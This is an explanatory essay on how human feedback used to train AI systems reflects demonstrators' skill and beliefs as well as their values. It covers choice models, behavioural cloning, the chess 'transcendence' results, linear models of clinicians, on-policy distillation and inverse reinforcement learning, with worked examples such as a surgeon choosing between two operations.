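# When human feedback shows what an expert can do rather than what they value

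## What feedback can reveal: goals, skill and beliefs

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people teach an AI system what to aim for, instead of writing the aim down as a formula. Formulas for anything beyond a simple game are hard to get right, and a slightly wrong one can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. So people drive the car, write the answer or guide the robot's arm to show the system how, or they judge how good the system's own attempt was. Someone who shows how to do a task is a demonstrator, someone who judges work done by others is a rater, and "annotator" covers both. The AI system that trains on their feedback is the learner.

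Companies that build chatbots rely heavily on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a reward model to predict which answer a rater would pick. The engineers then adjust the language model until its answers score well under the reward model. Work on robots and driving relies more on demonstration. The learner can copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called behavioural cloning, or infer the goal behind them, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

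All these methods aim to learn what people value from what they do and say. Feedback depends only in part on a person's values. It also depends on her skill, her beliefs about the world and the options open to her. Most methods treat feedback as evidence about values alone, so a learner that uses them can wrongly infer that a person does not want something when she is actually unable to do it.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward, has the vocabulary for stating this exactly. A *policy*, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. A *reward function*, r(s, a), assigns a number to taking a in s, and here it stands for what a person values. Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, hence the need for a *continuation value*:

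Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

This is the total reward to expect after taking a in s, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later. The expectation depends on who acts from then on. A pass in football has a higher continuation value if the team-mate who receives it can score. The *advantage* is the difference between one action and the average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

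Here V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would take in s. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage as the relative gain from choosing that action. Of these quantities, only the reward function concerns values alone. The others can all change when the actor becomes more skilful, even if nobody's values change.

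### A surgeon and her three signals

Suppose a surgeon can treat a condition with operation X or operation Y. She values a successful X at 10, a successful Y at 7, and a failure of either at 0. X is harder, and she succeeds at it only half the time. A surgical machine would do better at both.

| | Operation X | Operation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value if it succeeds | 10 | 7 |
| Surgeon's success rate | 50% | 90% |
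| Expected value when she operates | 5 | 6.3 |
| Machine's success rate | 95% | 98% |
| Expected value when the machine operates | 9.5 | 6.86 |

When the surgeon operates herself, she performs Y, because its expected value is 6.3 and X's is 5. When she compares a patient after a successful X with one after a successful Y, she prefers the result of X. Which operation she recommends for the machine depends on how good she thinks the machine is. If she knows that it succeeds at Y 98% of the time, which gives Y an expected value of 6.86, she will recommend X only if she believes the machine's success rate at X exceeds 68.6%, since a successful X is worth 10. If she assumes that the machine finds X as hard as she does, she will recommend Y, which by her own standard loses 2.64 in expected value per operation. She changes her mind when she sees the machine's record. The human study in *A Descriptive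 and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people do behave like this, as priming raters to believe different things about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

Her values stayed fixed throughout, but each signal reflected a different quantity. Her choice between the two patients follows the reward function. Her choice of operation follows the continuation value if she operates, and her recommendation follows the continuation value if the machine operates with the skill she imagines it has. Compared with a policy of tossing a coin between the operations, choosing X has an advantage of −0.65 if she operates and +1.32 if the machine does.

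A doctor who performs procedure Y instead of procedure X may value Y more, be poor at X, believe that X is more dangerous than it is, or work in a hospital without the equipment for X. Her choice alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. If she is poor at X, a learner that assumes she is equally good at both would wrongly conclude that she values Y more.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

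A common mathematical treatment of feedback comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They propose treating almost any kind of feedback as a choice, in which the person picks one option from a set and tends to pick options that lead to more reward. To apply the idea, a designer has to specify the set of options and a *grounding function*, which links each option to something the robot could do so that the reward function can score the option.

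The options are easy to identify in a comparison, where they are the two behaviours on the screen and each stands for itself. In a demonstration, they are all the courses of action the person could have demonstrated, although nobody lists them. Someone who switches a robot off could also have done nothing, so the options are "off" and "do nothing". "Off" stands for the robot's behaviour up to that moment followed by standing still, and "do nothing" stands for whatever the robot was about to do. Pressing the button therefore expresses a preference for the first course over the second, and the robot can learn from it that its plan was a bad one. Jeon and colleagues apply the idea even to the state of a room: if people regularly pass a carpet but it is untrodden, they have presumably chosen to walk around it.

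The rule for how people choose is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, and r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. A person who chooses like this is Boltzmann-rational. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option: at zero she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With β = 1, the surgeon would prefer the result of X about 95% of the time, because the gap in value is 3. She would perform Y about 79% of the time, because the gap there is only 1.3. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still use the same rule for demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections.

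Those two percentages came from putting the right numbers into the formula, 10 against 7 for the results and 6.3 against 5 for the operations. A learner does not have the second pair, and the standard form of the model has no term for the surgeon's success rate. Jeon and colleagues score a demonstration by the reward of the behaviour demonstrated. They also mention a variant that scores single actions by their continuation value under an optimal policy, which assumes that a perfect surgeon finishes the job. Lowering β does not fix this, because it moves her predicted choices closer to 50/50 but, at any positive β, the model still predicts the higher-scoring option more often. A surgeon who performs Y week after week is choosing consistently and sensibly given her skill, so it is wrong to describe her choice as noise. The same simplification appears in models of feedback from many raters.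 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, notes that a common model represents differences between annotators with one reliability parameter each, fixed across all contexts. One such parameter cannot represent a surgeon who is reliable at Y and unreliable at X.

Skill can instead be included in the set of options. If the options are "X as she would perform it" and "Y as she would perform it", worth 5 and 6.3, then the formula predicts her behaviour and recovers her values correctly. But this requires knowing that these are her options. Jeon and colleagues call implicit sets risky because a designer who never observes the set may get it wrong.

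Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined what happens then. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. They also point out that a robot may assume a person has capabilities she lacks, as in the surgeon's case.

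In one simulation, a robot had to learn the reward in a grid with patches of lava from a simulated person's demonstration. The person considered only routes that finished at the goal square, on the assumption that most people take "goal" to mean "end". The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. When the person demonstrated a long route that touched lava, the robot assumed she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong.

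In randomised trials on four other grids, Freedman and colleagues found that the median loss from such an error was zero for every type of mismatch they tried. Usually the robot's belief did not shift far enough to change what it did. Large losses occurred mainly when the two sets overlapped without either containing the other and the best option existed only in the robot's version. The loss in those cases could reach ten times the maximum for the most similar types of mismatch. At the extreme, the person's best available choice is the one that would be worst for her true values in the robot's version of the set, so the robot moves towards the opposite of what she wants. These are toy worlds with simulated people, so the frequencies don't generalise, but the same error can arise wherever an expert lacks an option that the learner assumes she has.

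### From performing to judging

Feedback ranges from showing to judging, with several familiar kinds in between. A policy-derived signal depends on what the annotator can or would do in the situation. An evaluative signal concerns how good something is, regardless of who produced it. The table orders six kinds of feedback by how much the annotator has to perform.

| Feedback | What the annotator does | Options she presumably chose from |
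|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carries out the whole task | Every course of action open to her |
| Edit | Rewrites part of the learner's output | Every version she could produce from the draft |
| Correction | Redirects the learner at one point | Every adjustment she could make there |
| Stop | Interrupts the learner | Stopping it or letting it continue |
| Comparison | Looks at two results and picks one | The two results |
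| Rating | Looks at one result and scores it | The points on the scale |

The ordering builds on an attribute that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls involvement. An annotator may generate behaviour, help generate it, or only observe it. Observing is the least demanding because she doesn't need to be able to do the task. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who can help a professional athlete without being able to play at the athlete's level. Correcting behaviour still belongs with performing the task. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that anyone giving a correction has to imagine an alternative course of action that would have turned out better.

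*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies people who revise text that a language model has drafted for them. A learner can use each revision in several ways. It can imitate the revised text as a demonstration, treat the revision as a comparison in which the new version beats the old, or count the changes and treat the count as a cost. Misra and colleagues warn that imitation can go wrong if the user improved the draft only partly and the result is still far from the best response, though the comparison would still hold. Their theory also assumes the user is skilled enough to have some chance, perhaps small, of producing the best response from any draft. Counting changes cannot distinguish a user who finds the draft perfect from one who cannot see how to improve it, because both leave it untouched.

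Stops are harder to classify. The survey groups them with comparisons under passive observation, but a person who stops a machine has to predict what it was about to do before she can compare that with halting. Her prediction depends on her experience. Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users let the agent run longer without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. A learner that treated every uninterrupted minute as approval would draw different conclusions from a novice than from an expert, even if both wanted the same program.

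People still collect demonstrations because each one carries a great deal of information. Larian and colleagues compared how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed them most, because a single demonstration rules out many alternatives, while a comparison, correction or stop rules out only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than corrections, demonstrations or stops did. But they assumed that β is infinite, which means their demonstrators perform perfectly. The surgeon's demonstration appears to rule out many alternatives, including the one she values most.

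Feedback that requires less performance from the expert still has to be interpreted. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers have read a simple score from a human trainer: as the reward itself, as a continuation value, or as an advantage over what the learner currently does. Suppose the surgical machine has always performed Y and now performs X successfully. On a scale that matched the surgeon's values, she would give it 10 if she is rating the result, 9.5 if she is rating the decision by its prospects, and 2.64 if she is rating the improvement over its usual behavior. Once the machine performs X every time, the improvement is zero and she may stop praising it. A learner that treats her scores as rewards would then conclude that X has become worthless. Zhang and colleagues cite a test with synthetic feedback in which the convergence of the learning algorithms depended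 critically on whether the feedback was of the kind the designers had assumed.

People also reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, as Jeon and colleagues note. A thumbs-up may therefore mean only that they expected worse. Comparisons are easier to interpret in this respect because the baseline is the other item on the screen.

Even a comparison may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, built preferences on the spot from whatever came to mind, and understood the same question differently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues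 removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random slips would tend to cancel out, so shifts of this size suggest that the inconsistent annotators erred in a common direction. Ghafouri and colleagues limit their doubts to ambiguous and value-laden questions. They think raters' choices probably do reflect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other.

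## Copying an expert's actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from a demonstrator. The learner uses records of situations and the actions people took in them to train a policy that predicts those actions. It doesn't try to infer the reward function, so it copies actions the demonstrator took because she lacked the skill for better ones as faithfully as those she took because she wanted the result. Under some conditions, a copy provably can't outperform the people it copies, but this limit is easy to get around. A copy can also perform much worse than they do.

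### The average of the demonstrators

Suppose that k people demonstrate a task, that person i follows the policy πᵢ(a | s), and that for each situation in the data one of them, drawn at random, supplies the action. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = −E[log π(a | s)]

where the expectation runs over the recorded situations and actions. The loss is small when the learner gave a high probability to what people went on to do. An action it predicted with probability 50% costs 0.69, and one it predicted with probability 1% costs 4.6.

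Because every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action, the actions recorded in a situation follow the average policy

π̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

The loss is the entropy of π̄, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π̄ and π. The learner can change only the divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the ideal clone is therefore π̄ itself. If three drivers in ten brake at an amber light and the rest drive on, the ideal clone brakes 30% of the time.

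Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a clone which draws its actions at random from π̄ cannot do better than the best demonstrator. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so the reward of an average policy is the average of the rewards:

R(π̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(πᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ)

A model trained to copy three demonstrators who score 50, 60 and 70 scores 60, which beats the weakest demonstrator but not the strongest.

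The proof treats each decision separately, with its own reward. When success depends on several decisions together, a learner can exceed the ceiling. For example, suppose candidates must answer both questions on an exam correctly to pass. One demonstrator always gets the first right and the second wrong, and another does the reverse, so neither ever passes. A learner that copied both equally often, one question at a time and ignoring its own earlier answer, would pass a quarter of the time. But the more important way to exceed the ceiling is to stop drawing actions at random.

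### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

Language models and similar systems have a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how closely their choices follow the probabilities they have learned. In its usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the learner almost always takes the most likely action.

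Whether this helps depends on how the demonstrators' mistakes are distributed. Imagine 100 chess players facing the same position. In one group, 40 of them find the best move and the other 60 scatter evenly over six worse ones, ten players to each. In another group, 40 also find the best move, but the other 60 all fall for the same blunder. A clone of either group plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At lower temperatures the two clones come apart:

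| Temperature | Chance of the best move, scattered mistakes | Chance of the best move, shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Taking the most likely action amounts to holding a vote among the demonstrators. In the first group, the best move wins with only 40% of the votes because no other move has more than 10%. If this happens in every position, with different players getting it right each time, the learner always finds the best move even though each player finds it only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature is enough to beat the demonstrators in two such cases. One has a single demonstrator who plays perfectly but sometimes picks a move at random. The other has a group of specialists, each perfect in her own area and random outside it.

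Both proofs assume that errors are random, but the shared blunder is a systematic error, one that goes in the same direction every time. The records show how often people play each move but not whether it is good, so more games would only make the learner more confident in the blunder. To correct it, the learner would need other information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a judge who can recognise the better move despite being unable to find it (the generation-verification gap).

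Limits of skill tend to produce systematic errors, such as the surgeon's habit of performing operation Y. If the surgical machine copied her mix of 79% Y and 21% X, it would score about 7.4 by her values. At a temperature near zero, it would always perform Y and score only 6.86. Always performing X would score 9.5, but lowering the temperature removes the occasional X as though it were noise.

### Chess players rated 1000

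Zhang and colleagues tested the voting idea on about a billion human games from the chess website Lichess, played between January and October 2023. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The networks weren't shown the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to a certain level, which was 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it didn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

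At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the first network nearly 500 points above its best demonstrator. At a temperature of 1, neither network surpassed its demonstrators, as the theorem predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its demonstrators at any temperature.

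To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move made by the network trained on the weakest players, and after the moves it might have made at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the average chance from 37.8% to just under 40%, and the network chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A gain of about two percentage points per move can matter over a whole game, and these games averaged 38 moves. The gain was concentrated in a small number of positions, and exceeded five points in some of them. This fits a familiar picture of weak players, who play reasonably until they make one terrible move. Different players make these mistakes in different positions, so a vote removes most of them.

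To explain why the network trained on players up to 1500 did not improve, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same does not hold for players rated 1500 and 2000. On this view, the better players' remaining mistakes are ones they share. In support, Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions were less varied in the games of higher-rated groups. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The evidence comes from only three networks, the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique, and moves become less varied whether players agree on a good move or a bad one.

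Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' answers on a reading comprehension test, though the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from. Zhang and colleagues interpret their results cautiously. The networks removed errors, but nothing in the results suggests that they produced ideas a human expert could not have had.

### Who demonstrates what

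The ceiling theorem also assumed that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the action in every situation. This is rarely true of people. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than doctors do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of specialization can make a clone better than its sources even at temperature 1.

Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes nine tenths of the legal texts and the doctor nine tenths of the medical ones, a clone that draws answers at random from those texts will be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of the time in both fields. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a clone can beat both in this way only if the expert who says more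 about a topic tends to be better at it.

There is also some protection against shared mistakes when the people who know better contribute more examples. If each of the 40 players who know the best move contributed twice as many examples of the position as each of the 60 who blunder, the best move would make up 57% of the data and would win the vote. When misinformed people contribute more, their mistakes are overrepresented instead.

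Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on language models using fictional people and places, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this fictional world. When 100 experts each had only a fifth of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1 it did about as well as a single expert. In another test, the experts wrote mostly about their own subjects. Some knew only 1% of the facts, yet with enough of them the model came close to a perfect score.

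The researchers also tried questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who composed a song and another might know where that composer was born, but neither knows both facts. A model that had to answer immediately got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often occur together. When it could write down the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right. These experiments show that the mechanisms work when the conditions hold. But the researchers set those conditions themselves, by choosing how independent the errors were and how closely the experts kept to their subjects, so the results give little evidence of how often human data meet them.

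### Formulas that outperformed clinicians

Psychologists found the same effect half a century before the chess study. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data on 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at every patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg then used a very simple form of behavioural cloning. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the true diagnoses.

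He then compared both the formulas' predictions and the clinicians' ratings with the patients' diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the formula's predictions correlated better with the diagnoses than did the ratings it was built to imitate. When he fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, their predictions still correlated better in 72% of the comparisons.

The reason can be worked out from an identity that Goldberg took from earlier research on judgement. It breaks a clinician's accuracy, measured as a correlation, into

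accuracy = G × E × S + N

E is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and G is how closely the clinician's implicit formula agrees with that one. S is how consistently the clinician applies her own formula, and N is what she gains from insights that a linear formula cannot express. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and N was about 0.05, so G × E × S + N is 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, close to the measured average of 0.28. Using the clinician's formula in her place loses N, but the formula is perfectly consistent, so S becomes 1 and the accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The typical clinician therefore gained about 0.05 from insight beyond her formula but lost about 0.07 by applying the formula inconsistently.

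Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians gave an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to correct. But the average was still less accurate than the best clinician (0.39) and a simple rule that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others (0.44). Averaging did not remove the clinicians' shared tendency to weight the scores wrongly. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgements will have them too.

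Nine years later Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described a test of whether the formula works by capturing the expert's real strategy and removing the noise. He and a colleague built formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction in which each score was supposed to count. On Goldberg's patients these formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the formulas that imitated clinicians. In three studies of judges who predicted how well graduate students would do, the random weights did as well as the judges' own or better. Equal weights beat the imitations in all of these studies. So the valuable part of the experts' knowledge was which facts to look at and whether each was a good or a bad sign. How they weighed these facts against one another added little and sometimes did harm.

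Later evidence supports the effect but suggests it is modest. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. The formula was more accurate than the people it imitated in 42 tasks, by an average of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, and the range of uncertainty for experts included zero. This resembles the chess result, where copying the weakest players brought the largest improvement, but Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise affected the gain.

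### When the teacher is better than the learner

An expert's move can be a bad choice for someone who doesn't know how to follow it up. A chess coach may recommend a sacrifice that wins by force if the player follows it with six exact moves. A pupil who copies the sacrifice but has to find those moves alone will usually end up a piece down. Taking a vote among coaches cannot fix this, because the coach's recommendation was not a mistake.

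AI developers face this problem when they train one language model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. If the student only copies the teacher's finished answers, it learns only from situations the teacher gets into, so its first mistake puts it in a situation it hasn't been trained on. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write its own answers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, the developers look up the probability that the teacher would have given it at that point. Training makes the token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and less likely if it is lower.

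The student now gets its corrections where it needs them, but they still reflect what suits the teacher. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, work out when following them does harm. Write the teacher's preference for an action, relative to the student's, as

w(a) = log π_T(a | s) − log π_S(a | s)

where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_S the student's. Let Q(s, a) be the continuation value when the student takes action a and then carries on alone, so that here it is the student's chance of ending up with a correct answer. Now move the student's choice at this one point a small distance ε towards the teacher's and leave everything it does afterwards unchanged. Each action's probability is multiplied by roughly 1 + ε(w(a) − w̄), where w̄ is the average of w over the student's own choices. Its expected success therefore changes at the rate

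Cov(w, Q)

which is the covariance between the teacher's preference and the student's continuation value. Imitation moves probability towards the actions that the teacher favours more than average. If the student also does better than average after those actions, imitation helps. If it does worse, imitation lowers its success even as it comes to resemble the teacher more closely.

Suppose the student faces a choice between two steps in a proof:

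| | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|
| Student picks it | 50% | 50% |
| Teacher picks it | 80% | 20% |
| Student succeeds afterwards | 30% | 60% |
| Teacher succeeds afterwards | 95% | 85% |

The student starts with a success rate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. The teacher's relative preference w is 0.47 for step A and −0.92 for step B, and its covariance with the student's prospects is about −0.10. If the student copies the teacher's choice completely, its success rate falls to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. The teacher is right to prefer A because the teacher succeeds more often with it, but the student lacks the ability that makes A a good choice. The same mistake occurs in the case of the surgeon and the machine, although there the less able party gave the demonstration. In both cases, a policy that is good given one actor's continuation values is passed to an actor with different ones.

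Xu and colleagues propose adjusting the strength of each correction depending on whether the student's finished answer was right. If it was, corrections that encourage what the student wrote count for more and corrections that discourage it count for less. If the answer was wrong, the opposite applies. No correction disappears entirely, and the total amount of correction per answer stays the same.

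The method was tested on seven sets of mathematics problems, with a student of 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher of 4 billion. The student solved 3.3% of the problems before training and 42.7% after ordinary on-policy distillation, so copying helped far more than it hurt overall. With the adjusted corrections it solved 46.2%, almost matching the teacher's 46.4%. Compared with ordinary distillation, the adjusted corrections also raised the score of a student the same size as the teacher from 48.4% to 50.8%, and the smaller student's score on a programming test from 59.6% to 61.2%.

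It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from fixing the mismatch. In one control experiment, Xu and colleagues shuffled the right-or-wrong verdicts among the student's answers, so the verdicts no longer carried any information about its work. On the three problem sets used for this control, the average fell from 45.8% to 44.1%, compared with 42.6% for ordinary distillation. About half of the gain therefore seems to remain without the information that was meant to produce it, although this compares single training runs with an average of three. Apart from the main comparison with the smaller student, all the results come from single runs. The mathematics establishes that imitation can backfire in this way, but the experiments did not measure how often the covariance is actually negative in a language model. The correction also needs tasks with answers that a program can check,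 and people mostly use human demonstrators for tasks that don't have them.

### Demonstrators who know more than the learner

An expert may also act on information that the learner never receives. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and she opens that box. The learner trains on many rounds of this, but its records contain only which box she opened and what was inside.

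In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The learner copies her faithfully, so it opens a box at random. It predicts that it will find the prize, because every opened box in its data contained one, but it will be wrong half the time. The learner's model is correct about the expert, since the prize is certainly in box 1 if she opens box 1. The learner errs by applying the same inference to its own action. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location only because she knew where it was, so the learner's random choice provides no such evidence.

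Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and express the difference in the notation of causal inference. P(prize | a) is the probability of a prize given that one observes action a, and here it equals 1. P(prize | do(a)) is the probability of a prize if one takes action a oneself, without the information that usually guides it, and here it equals ½. The learner should use the first for the expert's actions and the second for its own. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that discusses the example, explains that the second formula keeps the learner from treating its own action as evidence.

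The delusion can grow stronger with repeated choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 60% of the time and another 40%, and an expert who knows which is which plays the better one on 90% of her turns. A learner that copies her starts on machine 1 by chance, and loses. The loss should reduce the probability it gives to machine 1 being the better machine from 50% to 40%. But if the learner also counts its own choice as an expert's, the odds in favour of machine 1 become 9 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1, so it is 86% confident in machine 1 despite the loss. The learner will start on the worse machine half the time, and will then tend to stay there.

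Language models can make the same mistake with words. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that has learned from staff who knew the menu. When a customer asks what is available, the assistant has no menu to consult, so it gives a likely answer, cheeseburgers. It then treats its own statement as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The assistant has copied the staff's confidence without having the information that justified it.

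The learner can avoid this problem by updating its beliefs only on what happens after its actions, not on the fact that it took them. It guesses what the expert would have known, choosing each possibility with the probability it currently assigns to it, then acts as she would have acted on that knowledge, observes the result and guesses again. Ortega and colleagues note that this procedure, called Thompson sampling, converges to the expert's own policy under broad conditions. On the slot machines, it would move to the better machine after enough wins and losses. The designer must know that the expert had information the learner lacks and how that information affected her actions, which a record of those actions doesn't show. The problem largely disappears when the learner's observations reveal what she knew, as they would if the winning box had a mark that both of them could see.

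## Inferring goals from flawed demonstrations

A behavioral clone can only repeat what people did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the goal behind their actions, so that the learner can pursue it by better means. If a robot watches someone carry a bowl of soup and spill half of it, it should conclude that she wanted the soup to arrive, not that she wanted to spill it, and carry the next bowl more steadily. To make that inference, the robot has to know how well she can carry soup.

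### From actions to a reward function

The learner starts with a record of a person's actions, a family of candidate reward functions and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how her values turn into actions. Let θ stand for whatever is in doubt about the reward function, such as the value of a successful operation X. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Pick a candidate θ and suppose that it describes what the person values.
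2. Work out the continuation value Q_θ(s, a) of each action open to her. This requires a forecast of what follows each action, including how often it succeeds.
3. Turn these values into probabilities. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q_θ(s, a)).
4. Multiply the probabilities of all the actions she actually took. The product is the likelihood of her behaviour under θ.
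5. Do the same for the other candidates and compare them.

In the Bayesian version, the learner also weights each candidate by its prior probability P(θ), which gives

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · Πₜ [exp(β · Q_θ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σ exp(β · Q_θ(sₜ, a′))]

where the product runs over the recorded actions and each sum runs over the actions a′ she could have taken instead. Other versions simply keep the candidate with the highest likelihood, which is easier when there are very many of them.

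The reliability parameter β controls how strongly each action counts as evidence about the demonstrator's values. At a high β, a single action that would be foolish given a candidate goal almost rules that goal out, while at β = 0 her actions carry no information about her values. The forecast in step 2 should account for her skill, because it should describe what happens when she acts.

### What the surgeon's choice implies

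The first case is a surgeon who never slips and always performs the operation that is better given her own success rates. Let x be the value of a successful X and y the value of a successful Y. She succeeds at X half the time and at Y 90% of the time, so her choice of Y means that 0.9y ≥ 0.5x. A successful X is therefore worth at most 1.8 times as much as a successful Y. This bound is correct, since the true ratio is 10 to 7, or about 1.43.

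A learner that assumes the surgeon has the machine's success rates gets 0.98y ≥ 0.95x instead. It concludes that X is worth at most 1.03 times Y, which rules out the true ratio. The machine then performs Y every time and loses 2.64 per operation by the surgeon's values.

A learner given her success rates avoids this mistake but still can't determine which operation to perform. The machine should perform X whenever x is more than 1.03 times y, but the learner can infer only that x is at most 1.8 times y, so either operation could be right. This uncertainty at least gives the learner a reason to ask her. Watching her perform Y another thousand times would not help, because each operation would yield the same inequality.

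It would learn more from a less consistent surgeon. With β = 1 she performs Y about 79% of the time, so imagine a record of eight Ys and two Xs. Fix the value of Y at 7, and let the learner start out thinking that X is equally likely to be worth 4, 7 or 10. After those ten operations its beliefs are:

| Value of a successful X | Learner that knows her success rates | Learner that assumes the machine's |
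|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 44% |
| 7 | 23% | 56% |
| 10 (the truth) | 75% | Less than 0.001% |

Her occasional Xs show that the choice was close, which a perfect record of Ys would have hidden. With unlimited records and every possible value under consideration, the first learner would arrive at 10 and the second at 5.85. Both would then correctly predict that she performs Y 79% of the time, so checking its predictions would not reveal the second learner's error. A general theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from limitations. Even the first learner needs to know β. If it assumed β was 0.5, it would put X at 7.4, and if it assumed β was 2, it would put X at 11.3.

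Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that noise can be informative in this way. They describe two-action problems in which a perfect chooser behaves identically whatever her reward function is, while a Boltzmann-rational one behaves differently under each. They also found that bias can be informative. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions they tried, so a learner gained almost nothing from watching him. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and watching him removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. However, the learner had an exact model of his short-sightedness, which nobody has for a real driver.

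### Slips and habits

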